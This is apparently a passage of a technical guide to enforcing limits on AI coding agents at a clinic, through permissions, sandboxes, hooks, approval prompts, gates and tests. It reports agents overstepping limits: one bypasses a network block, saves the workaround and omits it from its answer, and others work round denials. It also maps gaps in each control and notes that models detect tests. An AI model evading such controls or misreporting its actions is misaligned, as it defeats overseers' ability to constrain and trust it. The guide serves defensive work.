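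The table includes the instruction file because an agent can save a workaround that later agents then repeat. In a small pilot by Jha and colleagues, Claude Code was told to persist until it reached its goal, and it bypassed a network block. It then saved the method in the project's memory, where later sessions would read it. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions.

### How a pipeline can grant what the agent can't

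An agent with no right to grant access can still edit the configuration files that grant it. Many teams define their cloud roles in such files, which a deployment pipeline applies with an administrator's permissions. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* describes highly autonomous coding agents as editing both these files and the pipelines.

At the clinic, it could happen like this:

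1. The agent's fix for the late reminders fails in staging, because the reminder program can't read a settings file in cloud storage.
2. The agent edits the file that describes the program's role, and gives the role access to all storage instead of that one file.
3. A developer reviews the change, concentrates on the scheduling code and approves it.
4. The pipeline reads the new description and sends the cloud provider a request to update the role.
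5. The provider checks the pipeline's permissions, which allow this, and makes the change.

The reminder program can now read the clinic's backups, although the agent never exceeded its own permissions and no system refused anything.

This is a version of the confused deputy problem. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* defines it as an entity that lacks permission for an action getting a more privileged entity to perform it. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. The directory also held the company's billing file, and when a user named that file, the compiler overwrote it.

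Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one it was using for each file. The pipeline has the same weakness. It acts on text from people and agents with far less authority than its own, and it doesn't check whether whoever wrote a line could have made that change directly. Hardy also points out that the compiler's code was correct when first written, and became wrong only when the compiler received the extra permission. Similarly, a pipeline that was safe when three administrators wrote all its files may be unsafe once an agent writes some of them.

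Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records wouldn't have one to give. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and found no agent framework that applies this approach from end to end. The clinic can get much of the benefit by splitting the pipeline's authority between two identities. One releases code and can't change access. The other changes access but runs only after a named person approves.

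### Ceilings that lower roles can't raise

A permission ceiling limits what an account can do, whatever permissions it receives later. AWS calls its version a permissions boundary. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, an account can do only what its ordinary policy and its boundary both allow, and the boundary grants nothing by itself. In one example, a user's boundary covers three services. Attaching a policy that allows the user to create accounts has no effect because the boundary doesn't include account management.

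The clinic's agent needs a permission ceiling of this kind that excludes all access management. If a developer later gives the agent's account a broad role to save time, the agent still can't grant any permissions.

The identity that changes access needs a different ceiling, because creating roles is part of its job. AWS describes this as the main use of boundaries. In its worked example, an administrator called María lets a colleague, Zhang, create users, provided that each one carries a fixed boundary. When Zhang forgets to attach it, AWS refuses the request. Two further statements stop Zhang from removing or rewriting the boundaries. Here they are with a policy name for the clinic:

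```json
[
  {
    "Sid": "NoBoundaryUserDelete",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "iam:DeleteUserPermissionsBoundary",
    "Resource": "*"
  },
  {
    "Sid": "NoBoundaryPolicyEdit",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:policy/ClinicCeiling",
    "Action": [
      "iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion",
      "iam:CreatePolicyVersion",
      "iam:DeletePolicyVersion",
      "iam:DeletePolicy"
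    ]
  }
]
```

The first statement prevents anyone under this policy from removing a user's permissions boundary, and the second prevents them from editing the boundary itself. Agents and pipelines usually run under roles rather than users, so the clinic would also have to deny `iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary`.

In the example, the ceiling still lets Zhang create a user with access to storage that he can't open himself, and AWS accepts that María is in effect trusting him with that storage. Zhang can also create access keys for every existing user except María, so he could get into a second administrator's account. In practice, an identity that can create accounts or keys has the access of every account it can create or enter. That is a good reason to keep an agent out of this work, even under a ceiling.

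AWS lets a resource, such as a stored secret, carry its own list of who may use it. In some cases, an entry on that list grants access even if the user's ceiling doesn't include the resource. An explicit denial in the ceiling always overrides the entry, so the clinic should explicitly deny the agent access to the secret store and the patient database's backups there.

PostgreSQL has no direct equivalent of a permissions boundary. The owner of a table can always grant others access to it and switch off its row-level security, so the agent's role shouldn't own any table outside the disposable test database.

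### Review by a named owner

Code-hosting services can require approval from particular people before anyone merges a change to particular files. At the clinic, the list of files that need this approval should include the role descriptions, the deployment workflows, any database change that contains a grant, the shared harness settings and the instruction file. It should also include the file that holds the list, because otherwise an unreviewed change could remove the other files from it.

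The owner should be someone other than the developer running the session. If the agent has its own account, the hosting service may accept that developer's approval as an independent review, even though the developer asked for the change.

Reviewing a workflow file before merging can be too late, because some services run the version on the agent's branch as soon as the agent pushes it. If that run can use the pipeline's administrator credentials, the agent's edit takes effect before anyone has read it. The clinic should restrict those credentials to jobs that run on the main branch.

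Surapani and colleagues say that permission changes, like payments and deletions, should always need fresh approval from the owner. They argue that the approval request should show the operation, its target, the data involved and the sources that influenced the agent, rather than only "Allow this action?" They would also require new approval when an agent gains a tool. An agent approved to read a calendar has more access once someone connects it to email, even though its role hasn't changed.

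### One identity proposes, another applies

Suppose the reminder program should skip public holidays, which are listed in a table it has never used. The agent writes the code, and the test fails with "permission denied for table clinic_holidays". The quickest fix is to run the program as the database owner, which would also give it access to every patient's record.

Under the fourth limit, the agent writes a proposal instead:

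```sql
-- PROPOSAL, not applied
-- Reason: the reminder job must skip public holidays
GRANT SELECT ON app.clinic_holidays TO reminder_service;

-- To undo:
-- REVOKE SELECT ON app.clinic_holidays FROM reminder_service;
```

The owner checks that the table contains no patient data and that the grant is read-only and goes to the reminder program, not the agent. The owner then runs the command with their own login, which the agent can't use. This takes a few minutes.

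The owner should stop on seeing any of four phrases. `ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA` covers every table in the schema, and `TO PUBLIC` gives every login access. `ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES` sets access to tables created later. `WITH GRANT OPTION` lets the recipient grant the same access to others, which is a power that this limit withholds.

A grant could also reach the live database inside an ordinary schema change, which the clinic's pipeline applies automatically. An automated check can send any schema change file containing the word `GRANT` to the owner. The check won't catch a command assembled from pieces when the file runs, so the second developer still has to read the file.

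### Settings the agent can't write

The harness's settings are often files on the machine where the agent works. Claude Code has some protection against an agent that edits them. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, nobody can change the permission mode by asking in the chat. Claude Code also ignores its two most permissive modes if a project's settings files select them, which is sensible because the agent may be able to edit those files.

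An organisation can go further with managed settings, which an administrator installs in a system folder. On Linux, Anthropic puts this folder at `/etc/claude-code/`. According to IT guidance from the University of Vermont, users can't override a denial in these settings. This protection depends on the agent being unable to write to the folder. On a machine like the ones in the meltdown tests, where administrator commands need no password, an agent could rewrite the settings. The clinic should remove passwordless administrator rights from any account an agent uses.

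In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the developer. *Claude Code Auto Mode* lists granting cloud or repository permissions among the actions the mode blocks by default. This review is a useful extra layer, but it relies on a model's judgement, so it can't replace a hard ceiling on the agent's permissions.

### How narrow the agent's other rights should be

A ban on granting access does not determine how much access the agent should have initially. Surapani and colleagues describe five levels at which an organisation can narrow that access.

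| Level | What it restricts | Example for the late reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Which tools the agent can see | Code search and tests, but no cloud tools |
| Call | Whether the current step needs the tool | The issue tracker only when reading or answering the report |
| Argument | What the agent can apply the tool to | Issue 212 and no other issue |
| Returned data | How much of the result reaches the model | The text of the issue without the receptionist's name |
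| Delegation | What a helper agent receives | A helper that searches the code can't edit it |

The objection to narrowing permissions is that it blocks legitimate work and leads staff to grant much broader access. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many approval requests lead to blanket "remember my approval" grants, and that heavy procedures encourage staff to run unregistered agents. Auto mode can easily refuse legitimate work. Anthropic explains that by default it trusts only the working folder and the repository's own remote copies, so it can block a push to the company's other repositories until someone lists them as trusted.

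False refusals may also make agents less safe, because agents tend to look for a way round errors such as "permission denied". When Jha and colleagues checked 406 successful runs without a simulated error, they found one unsafe action of medium severity and none of high severity.

This is a good argument against very narrow rights but a weak one against the ban on granting access, because a coding task rarely requires the agent to grant anything itself, and proposing a change takes little effort. The clinic can give the agent broad access to harmless data, such as the whole test database, as long as the upper limit on its permissions stays in place. It should also count refusals. If the owner has approved the same read permission for three tasks in a row, that permission probably belongs in the agent's standing role.

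Error messages for refused actions should also state that the restriction is deliberate and name the person to ask. Two of the three models that Lim and Neo tested stopped unlocking files once a written rule made the restriction clear, and a plain error message might have a similar effect. The third model, Kimi K3, did not stop, so it would still need the ceiling.

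## Enforcing the limits outside the model

A limit on the permissions of the agent's cloud role works even with a model like Kimi K3, because the cloud provider enforces it regardless of the model's output. The clinic can add other checks that run before the agent's requests take effect. Each check uses different information, such as the text of a command, a file path, a network address or the identity of an account, so each misses things that another can catch.

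Suppose the agent, still looking into the late reminders, asks to run a command that reads the live appointments table. The instruction file may discourage the request, but if the agent makes it anyway, the harness can refuse the command, the developer can decline it, a script can inspect it, the operating system can block the connection, and the database can reject the login. A check on the finished code would come too late, because the rows would already be in the prompt.

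### Instruction files and permission rules

An instruction file can express more than any other layer, including the purpose of a limit, but it works only if the model follows it. In OverEager-Bench, a written boundary had only a small effect across a broad mix of tasks.

Permission rules are settings in the harness that match an action's command or path and then allow the action, refuse it or ask the developer. Claude Code checks the rules that refuse first, then those that ask, then those that allow, and applies the first match. So if the clinic refuses every command that starts with `aws`, the tool for Amazon's cloud, a developer can't add an exception for a harmless one. This is right for a hard limit, though it would be a nuisance for an ordinary preference. If a rule refuses an entire tool, Claude Code removes that tool from the list the model receives.

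Claude Code applies rules for shell commands by comparing text. It splits a chain of commands and checks each part, but a rule doesn't match the same program called in a different form. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Rules for files have a similar gap because they cover the built-in file tools and common commands such as `cat`, but not a script that opens the file itself.

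In tests by Hegelich and colleagues, a fixed list of patterns blocked 43.9% of the attacks and none of the ordinary work. A small language model that judged each action blocked every attack, but it also refused 98.3% of the ordinary work. The researchers chose the attacks and were presenting a system of their own, so another list could do better or worse. Permission rules are still worth writing, because they stop a command when the agent writes it in its usual form.

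### How people answer approval prompts

A developer who reads a request carefully can notice mistakes that no rule could catch, such as running the right command on the wrong server. But the evidence suggests that few developers read carefully once requests become routine.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users would refuse a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

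Developers on a live system might do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own code and had little to lose by approving commands. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since the same post announced that a classifier would replace the prompts by default. But even developers who rejected dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did would still approve nearly half of them.

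Users do push back on larger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. A few substantial approvals probably work better than many small ones, which is a good reason to reserve approvals for decisions like merging the reminder fix or adding a library.

Developers also tend to switch the prompts off over time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all prompts.

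Auto mode replaces the prompts with a classifier, a second model that blocked 937 (89.0%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

The classifier did somewhat worse on harder cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

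A hard limit applies whether or not the user agrees. Organisations can now add "hard deny" rules, which tell the classifier never to allow certain actions, even if a user requests them. These rules suit the four limits well, but a model still decides whether an action falls under them. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the classifier stopped Claude from using a role with full administrative control. A cap on the permissions of the agent's own account would have blocked that without any judgement about what the user wanted.

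In both posts, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its study suggests that a mid-session prompt is a poor place for that review. The clinic requires a person to run any command the agent drafts, which seems safer because it takes more than pressing a key.

### Hooks

A hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, for example before each tool call. In Claude Code, a hook that runs before a tool call receives the call's details and can block the call, prompt the developer to approve it or allow it.

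A hook is an ordinary program, so it can apply rules too complicated for a simple pattern. The clinic could write one that blocks any database command that names the live server or any web search that contains a phone number. The hook could also record tool calls in the clinic's log.

A hook examines the request but not everything the request sets off. If the agent runs a script, the hook receives the script's name but has to open the file to determine what the script does. A check before the call also can't detect a patient's name in an error message that the call returns.

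A rule that refuses a call still applies even if a hook approves the call. But hooks run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access, so an agent that could edit a hook could use it to escape the sandbox. The clinic should keep hooks in a folder the agent can't write to.

Anthropic also describes add-ons called mods, which can approve a call after a hook or a rule has refused it. By default, they can do this only on a machine with no managed settings and no company login for the session, so installing managed settings also stops mods from overriding the hooks.

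### The sandbox

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what the agent's processes can read, write or reach over the network. It applies to the running program, so the wording of the command doesn't matter. It restricts access by path and destination, but not by why a program opens a file or whether the file contains patient data.

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. Guidance from the University of Vermont describes the file tools and the shell as two separate ways to reach a user's files. A sandbox setting that hides a folder from shell commands doesn't hide it from the file tools. A permission rule against reading the folder blocks both, because Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox's restrictions.

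Anthropic leaves the sandbox off by default, and turning it on isn't enough by itself:

- Sandboxed commands can still read most of the computer. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, this includes the files where developers usually keep cloud keys.
- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. On Windows, it works only inside a Linux subsystem called WSL2.
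- If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may try it again outside. A rule that already allows the command also approves the retry, so the developer may never see a prompt.

The clinic can change all three in its managed settings:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Bash(aws *)",
      "Bash(terraform *)",
      "Read(.env)",
      "Read(~/.aws/**)",
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)"
    ],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
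  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The rules under `deny` refuse two cloud tools and hide the usual credential files. The next line turns off the mode that skips permission prompts. In the last group, `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` stops the retries. That setting also makes Claude Code ignore anything in the project's files that would move a command out of the sandbox, which matters because the agent can often edit those files.

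A stronger option is to run the whole harness inside a container or a virtual machine, so that the file tools, MCP servers and hooks are behind the same boundary as the shell. The clinic's container could hold only the repository, the tests and the disposable database of invented appointments. The agent then can't read the developer's cloud keys, because they aren't in the container.

### The network allow-list

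A network allow-list names the only hosts the agent's commands may contact. Claude Code's list starts empty, and in the ordinary mode Claude Code prompts the developer when a command needs a new host. An administrator can have it refuse new hosts automatically instead, which is the better choice given how people answer prompts.

Anthropic argues that file limits and network limits work only when used together. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out any key it can read, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

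Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the destination's name against the list, but it doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't check what the agent sends. If the clinic allows its code-hosting service, the agent could still post a patient's details in a public issue there.

The list also can't stop an appointment row from reaching the model provider, because the agent only works if the harness can connect to the provider.

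A proxy can apply more precise checks than a list of hosts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for the online version of Claude Code that handles all traffic between the agent and GitHub. It works much like a credential broker, adding the real access token only after checks such as whether the agent is pushing only to the branch set for the session. It can therefore allow one push and block another on the same host.

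### What rules and a sandbox cover together

Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, examined how well these layers hide files from an agent when the compiler still needs to read them. Roy used Claude Code on a physics program that wouldn't build without some unpublished models, and needed to keep those models away from the agent.

Roy listed 15 ways the contents of a protected file could reach the agent and classified each against the permission rules and the sandbox.

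| Covered by | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| Both permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The agent also ran in a container, but the container covered none of the 15, because the protected files had to be inside it. The counts are one person's classification of one set-up, and Roy did not run 13 of the 15. They show where each layer could apply but don't measure how often an agent would get past one.

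The list of refusals was also hard to maintain. It grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks, although Roy was protecting the same two paths throughout. The last revision added 30 rules but no new commands. Fifteen commands had been blocked for one path but not the other, and nobody had noticed. A list of forbidden commands has the same weakness as a blocklist for log fields.

The refusals also stopped harmless work. Roy counted 64 refusals over seven weeks. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands, and Claude Code refused the whole chain because one part matched a rule.

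According to GitHub documentation quoted by Roy, Copilot's command-line tool and its agent mode in code editors don't support the setting that hides files from Copilot. Cursor warns that its ignore file doesn't restrict the agent's terminal or MCP tools. A clinic that uses either product shouldn't count on these settings to hide an export of patient records.

Roy's problem was unusually hard because the build needed the secret files. The clinic can avoid most of it because its tests need neither patient data nor a password.

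### The target system's own permissions

Limits can be enforced most reliably in the system that holds the data, because every request has to reach it. The system checks the account and the operation requested, so a read-only role blocks writes whether the agent typed the command, ran a script or used another tool.

This layer can't distinguish the agent from a developer who shares its login, or detect when a permitted action is a mistake. If the agent's account may delete rows, the database will delete them even when the agent has chosen the wrong table. Each system also enforces only its own permissions, so the clinic has to set the agent's permissions in every system the agent can reach, including the code-hosting service and the cloud account.

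### A gate that requires scans before a push

The last layer checks the finished work when the agent commits it, pushes it to the shared server or asks to release it. A check at this point can examine the whole change, which a rule about single commands can't do, but it can't undo anything that happened during the session.

A simple gate might require a scan to pass before each push. An agent could satisfy it by scanning first and editing the code afterwards. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a gate that rules this out. Their program, FORGE, records the agent's actions and which earlier events each one depended on, then checks every new action against a set of logical rules. For the Copilot agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor, they wrote three conditions for a push:

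- A scan for secrets has to pass after every edit.
- A scan for security faults in the code has to pass after every edit.
- A scan for known vulnerabilities has to pass after every change to the list of outside libraries.

For each kind of scan, the rule has this form:

```text
Refuse the push if there is an edit e
with no passing scan s such that  e → s → push
```

The arrow means that the earlier event could have influenced the later one. Suppose the clinic's agent corrects the time offset, runs both code scans successfully, then changes one more line and tries to push. The gate blocks the push because no scan ran after the last edit.

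In the researchers' demonstration, the agent added a search page to a small web application. The page put visitors' text straight into a database query, which would let a stranger run commands on the database. The code passed the ordinary tests, but FORGE blocked the push and reported which scan was missing. The scan found the fault, the agent fixed it, and the push went through once the scans passed. Another rule blocked further editing when more than 1,000 changed lines were waiting for a scan, to catch faults earlier.

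FORGE guarantees that no refused action runs, but only if it intercepts every relevant action and records events accurately. Intercepting every relevant action is difficult. In this case study, FORGE detected a push by looking for certain text in the command, so, like a permission rule, it could miss a push written differently. It also relies on the scanners, so any fault they miss will pass the gate. The case study shows how the gate works but doesn't measure how often it fails.

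The clinic should therefore run the same scans again on the server that receives the push, as it does for secrets. The gate on the developer's machine is still useful because the agent learns about a fault while it is working on the code.

### Which layer supports which limit

The table shows what each layer can contribute to each of the four limits.

| Layer | No writes to production | No patient data | No secrets | No changes to access |
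|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | States the limit | States the limit | States the limit | States the limit |
| Permission rules | Refuse known commands | Hide listed files | Hide listed files | Refuse known commands |
| Approval prompts | A person may notice | A person may notice | A person may notice | A person may notice |
| Hooks | Look for the live server's name | Look for identifiers in requests | Look for keys in requests | Look for words such as `GRANT` |
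| Sandbox | Blocks the connection, if it limits the network | Hides local exports | Hides credential files | Protects settings files |
| Network allow-list | Blocks the live server | Blocks unlisted hosts, but not the model provider | Blocks unlisted hosts, but not the model provider | Blocks the cloud's control plane |
| Target system's permissions | Reject the write | Return only permitted data | Refuse access to the secrets store | Reject the change |
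| Commit or deployment gate | Holds back a faulty release | Finds some identifiers | Finds some keys | Sends the change to its owner |

The limits on production and access are enforced mainly through the target system's permissions, and the limits on patient data and secrets mainly by keeping both out of the agent's environment.

If the clinic can set up only part of this at first, it should start with a separate agent account that has very few permissions and a container with a short network allow-list. It can add permission rules and hooks later. These reduce the number of requests that reach the stronger layers and can give the agent a clear reason for a refusal.

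### Nine agents at a healthcare company

Maiti describes a credential broker that a healthcare technology company planned as one of several such layers. Maiti was an executive at the company, which ran nine agents, each on its own virtual machine. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source harness that gives agents broad access to a machine and lets them edit their own instructions.

An audit on 11 March 2026 found 12 keys in one agent's shell settings, including tokens for GitHub and Amazon's model service. On other machines, it found a stored key and a file of credentials that any user could read. Six of the nine machines had only minor problems or none. The company fixed the four most serious problems the same day.

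The company's new design has four layers:

1. Isolation: each agent runs in a container with an extra barrier between its programs and the host machine's operating system.
2. A credential proxy: the broker that keeps the keys away from the agent.
3. Network limits: each kind of agent can contact only a short list of hosts. The research and development agents had three.
4. Labelled input: the harness attaches a trusted record of who sent each message, and marks outside text as untrusted.

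Maiti calls the labelling the most brittle of the four, since it works only if the model follows the labels. The other three don't depend on the model. The isolation slowed sequential file reads by about 20% to 40% and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer, so users would hardly notice.

The paper gives stronger evidence that the problem exists than that its design solves it. Maiti reports a 90-day deployment, but the dated stages cover only about five weeks, from 3 February to 11 March. The paper describes the four-layer design as the target of a migration that was still under way, and in the latest dated stage the agents' keys were still in files on their machines. Maiti checks the design against 11 cases from another study of agents and concludes that it directly addresses nine, but reports no attacks on the finished system.

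The clinic shouldn't copy the company's audit method. The company used another AI agent that could log in to all nine machines and make repairs. Maiti acknowledges that this access made the agent the most valuable target of all. An ordinary scanner with read-only access could find keys in settings files and wouldn't need to follow instructions in plain English.

### What enforcement costs

Strict limits make agents slower and less successful. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Boundary-Bench, which adds security restrictions to 89 existing command-line tasks. The study tested 12 agents, each a model paired with a harness, and gave each agent three attempts at every task under each policy.

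Under the strictest policy, the agent had no administrator rights and no way to gain them. It could write to only a few folders and could contact only 205 listed domains and its own model provider. Every agent did worse, losing between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points of success, and costing between 16.0% and 167.3% more. The agents at the extremes were:

| Agent | Success lost (percentage points) | Extra cost |
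|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 7.1 | 167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 18.0 | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 18.3 | 21.4% |

Grok had the largest increase in cost, but its average rose only from about $0.52 to $1.39 per task, which is small next to the cost of a developer's time. For most organisations, the drop in task success will matter more.

Part of that loss was unavoidable, because seven of the 89 tasks required something the policy forbids. The researchers confirmed that the other 82 were still solvable, and on those the losses were smaller, between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

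Average success on the 82 tasks fell from 72.5% with no restrictions to 66.9% without administrator rights, and to 65.1% under the full policy. Most of the loss came from removing administrator rights. The clinic can't restore those rights without exposing the harness's settings, but it can install the agent's tools in advance so that the agent needs them less often.

When the policy blocked them, the agents rarely gave up early, but they ran out of time or produced wrong solutions more often. In 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks, almost all the added cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code. These workarounds were harmless because the operating system enforced the policy. This persistence is a problem when the only barrier is a rule that checks a command's wording.

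The agents discovered the restrictions only through errors. An instruction file that lists the permitted hosts and folders might prevent some of the wasted effort, though the researchers didn't test this.

Boundary-Bench measures only how the restrictions affect the agents' work, not how much security the clinic would gain from them. Its policy restricts writing, network access and privileges but not reading. Many of its tasks involve setting up software from scratch, which requires more downloads and administrator rights than changing the reminder program would.

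An organisation can estimate how much its limits will hinder an agent before giving it any work. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the strictest policy, average success fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The clinic could run the builds and tests for twenty recent repairs inside the planned container, without an agent. Each failure would show a host, folder or tool that the container lacks. The owner of the rule sheet could then decide whether to add it or leave that kind of repair to a person.

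## Testing the limits and responding when one is broken

Rerunning old builds in the planned container shows whether the agent could still do useful work there, but not whether the four limits hold. A permission rule with a misspelt path may cause no error, so the clinic might not discover the mistake until an agent reads the file the rule was meant to protect.

### A test for each limit

An acceptance test attempts the forbidden action and confirms that it fails. A script should make the attempt, using the agent's account inside the agent's container. If a developer instead asks the agent to cancel a live appointment and the model declines, the clinic has tested the model's behavior but not whether the database would reject the command.

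A refusal from the database proves little by itself, because the login might have expired or the script might name a table that doesn't exist. In the Corvic test, Kenney and colleagues paired requests that had to fail with one that had to succeed, because every request would also have failed if the program had no network connection. The clinic can do the same in its own tests.

| Limit | What must never happen | What must succeed |
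|---|---|---|
| No writes to production | The agent's account moves an appointment in the live database | The same account moves one in the test database, and the booking system moves the live one |
| No patient data | The name of an invented patient in the live database appears somewhere else | A search finds the name after a tester puts it in a log |
| No secrets | Anyone uses a planted key | An alert arrives when a tester uses the key |
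| No changes to access | The agent's account grants itself access to the live appointments table | The owner of the rule sheet makes the same grant to a temporary account, then removes it |

The write test should target an invented patient's appointment, so that no real patient is affected if the limit fails. It should also call any database function that changes appointments, since a function can write with its creator's permissions.

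If the agent logs in to a replica, a refused write shows only that the replica is read-only, so the owner should also check the permissions of the agent's database role on the live server.

The grant test should check the resulting permissions rather than the message PostgreSQL returns. If a role can read a table but can't grant that access to others, trying to grant it produces only a warning, and the command appears to finish normally.

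An agent can also fail a test because the test is faulty. Davidovich and colleagues found that the original scoring program for one Boundary-Bench task scored agents at 0% under the strictest policy, although many had reached the goal. A corrected version scored them at 80.6%.

### Canary patients and canary secrets

The clinic's canary patient is a fake record planted in the live database. It needs a name that no real patient is likely to share and a phone number the clinic controls, because the reminder program will send messages to that number. The billing system must skip the record, or the clinic could claim money for an appointment that never happened.

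A scheduled job can then search the repositories, logs, issue tracker and agents' transcripts for the name. The job and its list of names should be stored where the agent can't read them. The experiment with planted identifiers in synthetic records showed that searching only the agent's answers would miss many lookups.

One canary will usually catch a copy of the whole table but miss a small extract. If a developer exports 40 of a clinic's 8,000 appointments at random, the chance of including the table's only canary is 0.5%. With 20 canaries, the chance of including at least one is about 10%. Developers usually export the rows that failed, so it helps to give some canaries the irregularities that tend to cause faults, such as a phone number with a country code.

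A canary secret is a key that gives access to nothing but triggers an alert when anyone tries to use it. The clinic can put one in a settings file like those where agents have found real keys. An alert means that an agent, or someone who copied the key, tried to use it. A lack of alerts may only mean that the alert is broken, so a tester should trigger it every month or so to check that it works.

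### A check before each session

A passed test shows only that a limit held when it was tested. In two of Kenney and colleagues' results, requests for cloud credentials timed out. They say the timeouts showed that the addresses were unreachable during that run, but didn't prove that they always would be. Settings also become different across machines over time. On the nine machines that Maiti describes, the company found different software versions and inconsistent security controls.

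Davidovich and colleagues handled this by testing every restriction before each run and refusing to start if one was missing. A short script can do much the same for the clinic:

```bash
#!/bin/sh
set -u
. /etc/agent-check.conf    # addresses, in a file the agent can't edit

must_work() { "$@" >/dev/null 2>&1 || { echo "BROKEN: $*"; exit 1; }; }
must_fail() { "$@" >/dev/null 2>&1 && { echo "OPEN: $*"; exit 1; }; }

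must_work pg_isready -t 5 -h "$TEST_DB"
must_fail pg_isready -t 5 -h "$LIVE_DB"
must_work curl -s -m 5 "https://$CODE_HOST"
must_fail curl -s -m 5 "https://$UNLISTED_HOST"
must_work test -w "$PROJECT_FOLDER"
must_fail test -w /etc/claude-code

exec claude
```

Each pair uses the same program, so a missing program stops the session instead of being mistaken for a successful block. The script uses `pg_isready`, which checks whether a database server responds, because a login attempt would fail without a password even if the network allowed the connection.

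The check on the live database would also pass if the database server had moved to a new address, so the clinic should confirm the address from a machine that is allowed to reach it. The script tests only the container, so the restrictions that Claude Code applies after it starts need a separate test from inside a session.

### What a clean record shows

If the clinic gives an agent 300 realistic tasks and it never tries to cross a limit, the true rate of attempts could still be about 1%. When an event hasn't occurred in n cases and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. The calculation comes from medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed surgeons' reports of no complications from a new kind of operation.

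The rule assumes that trials are independent and that each has the same probability p of a violation. The chance of n clean trials is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Highest rate not ruled out | Violations in 10,000 sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
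| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) gives the figure for ten trials and criticises the common practice of letting an agent work unattended after ten clean approvals. At 100 tasks a week, the clinic would need nearly six years to reach 30,000 tasks.

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower or zero. But a small test can easily miss a real problem. OpenAI flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious unrequested actions in about one in 1,600 internal coding tasks. An agent with that rate would complete 300 independent trials without a violation about 83% of the time.

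The trials also have to be independent. If the clinic runs 30 tasks ten times each and the agent does nearly the same thing every time, the 300 runs provide little more evidence than 30 trials would, so even with no violations, the true violation rate could be almost 10%. If a developer approved each action, a clean record reflects the developer's decisions as well as the agent's, so it is weaker evidence of how the agent would behave alone.

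The rule applies to behaviour that varies from run to run, such as a model's choices. A database that rejects a write today will reject the same write tomorrow unless someone changes its settings, so repeating that test 300 times in one afternoon adds almost no evidence. Limits outside the model therefore have another advantage, because the clinic can confirm that they work with a few paired tests, while years of testing couldn't give it the same assurance about a model.

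### Why test tasks may not resemble real work

The 3/n rule assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of real ones, but models can sometimes tell tests from real tasks. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's readings of a model's internal activity. Anthropic found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. It found such signs in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

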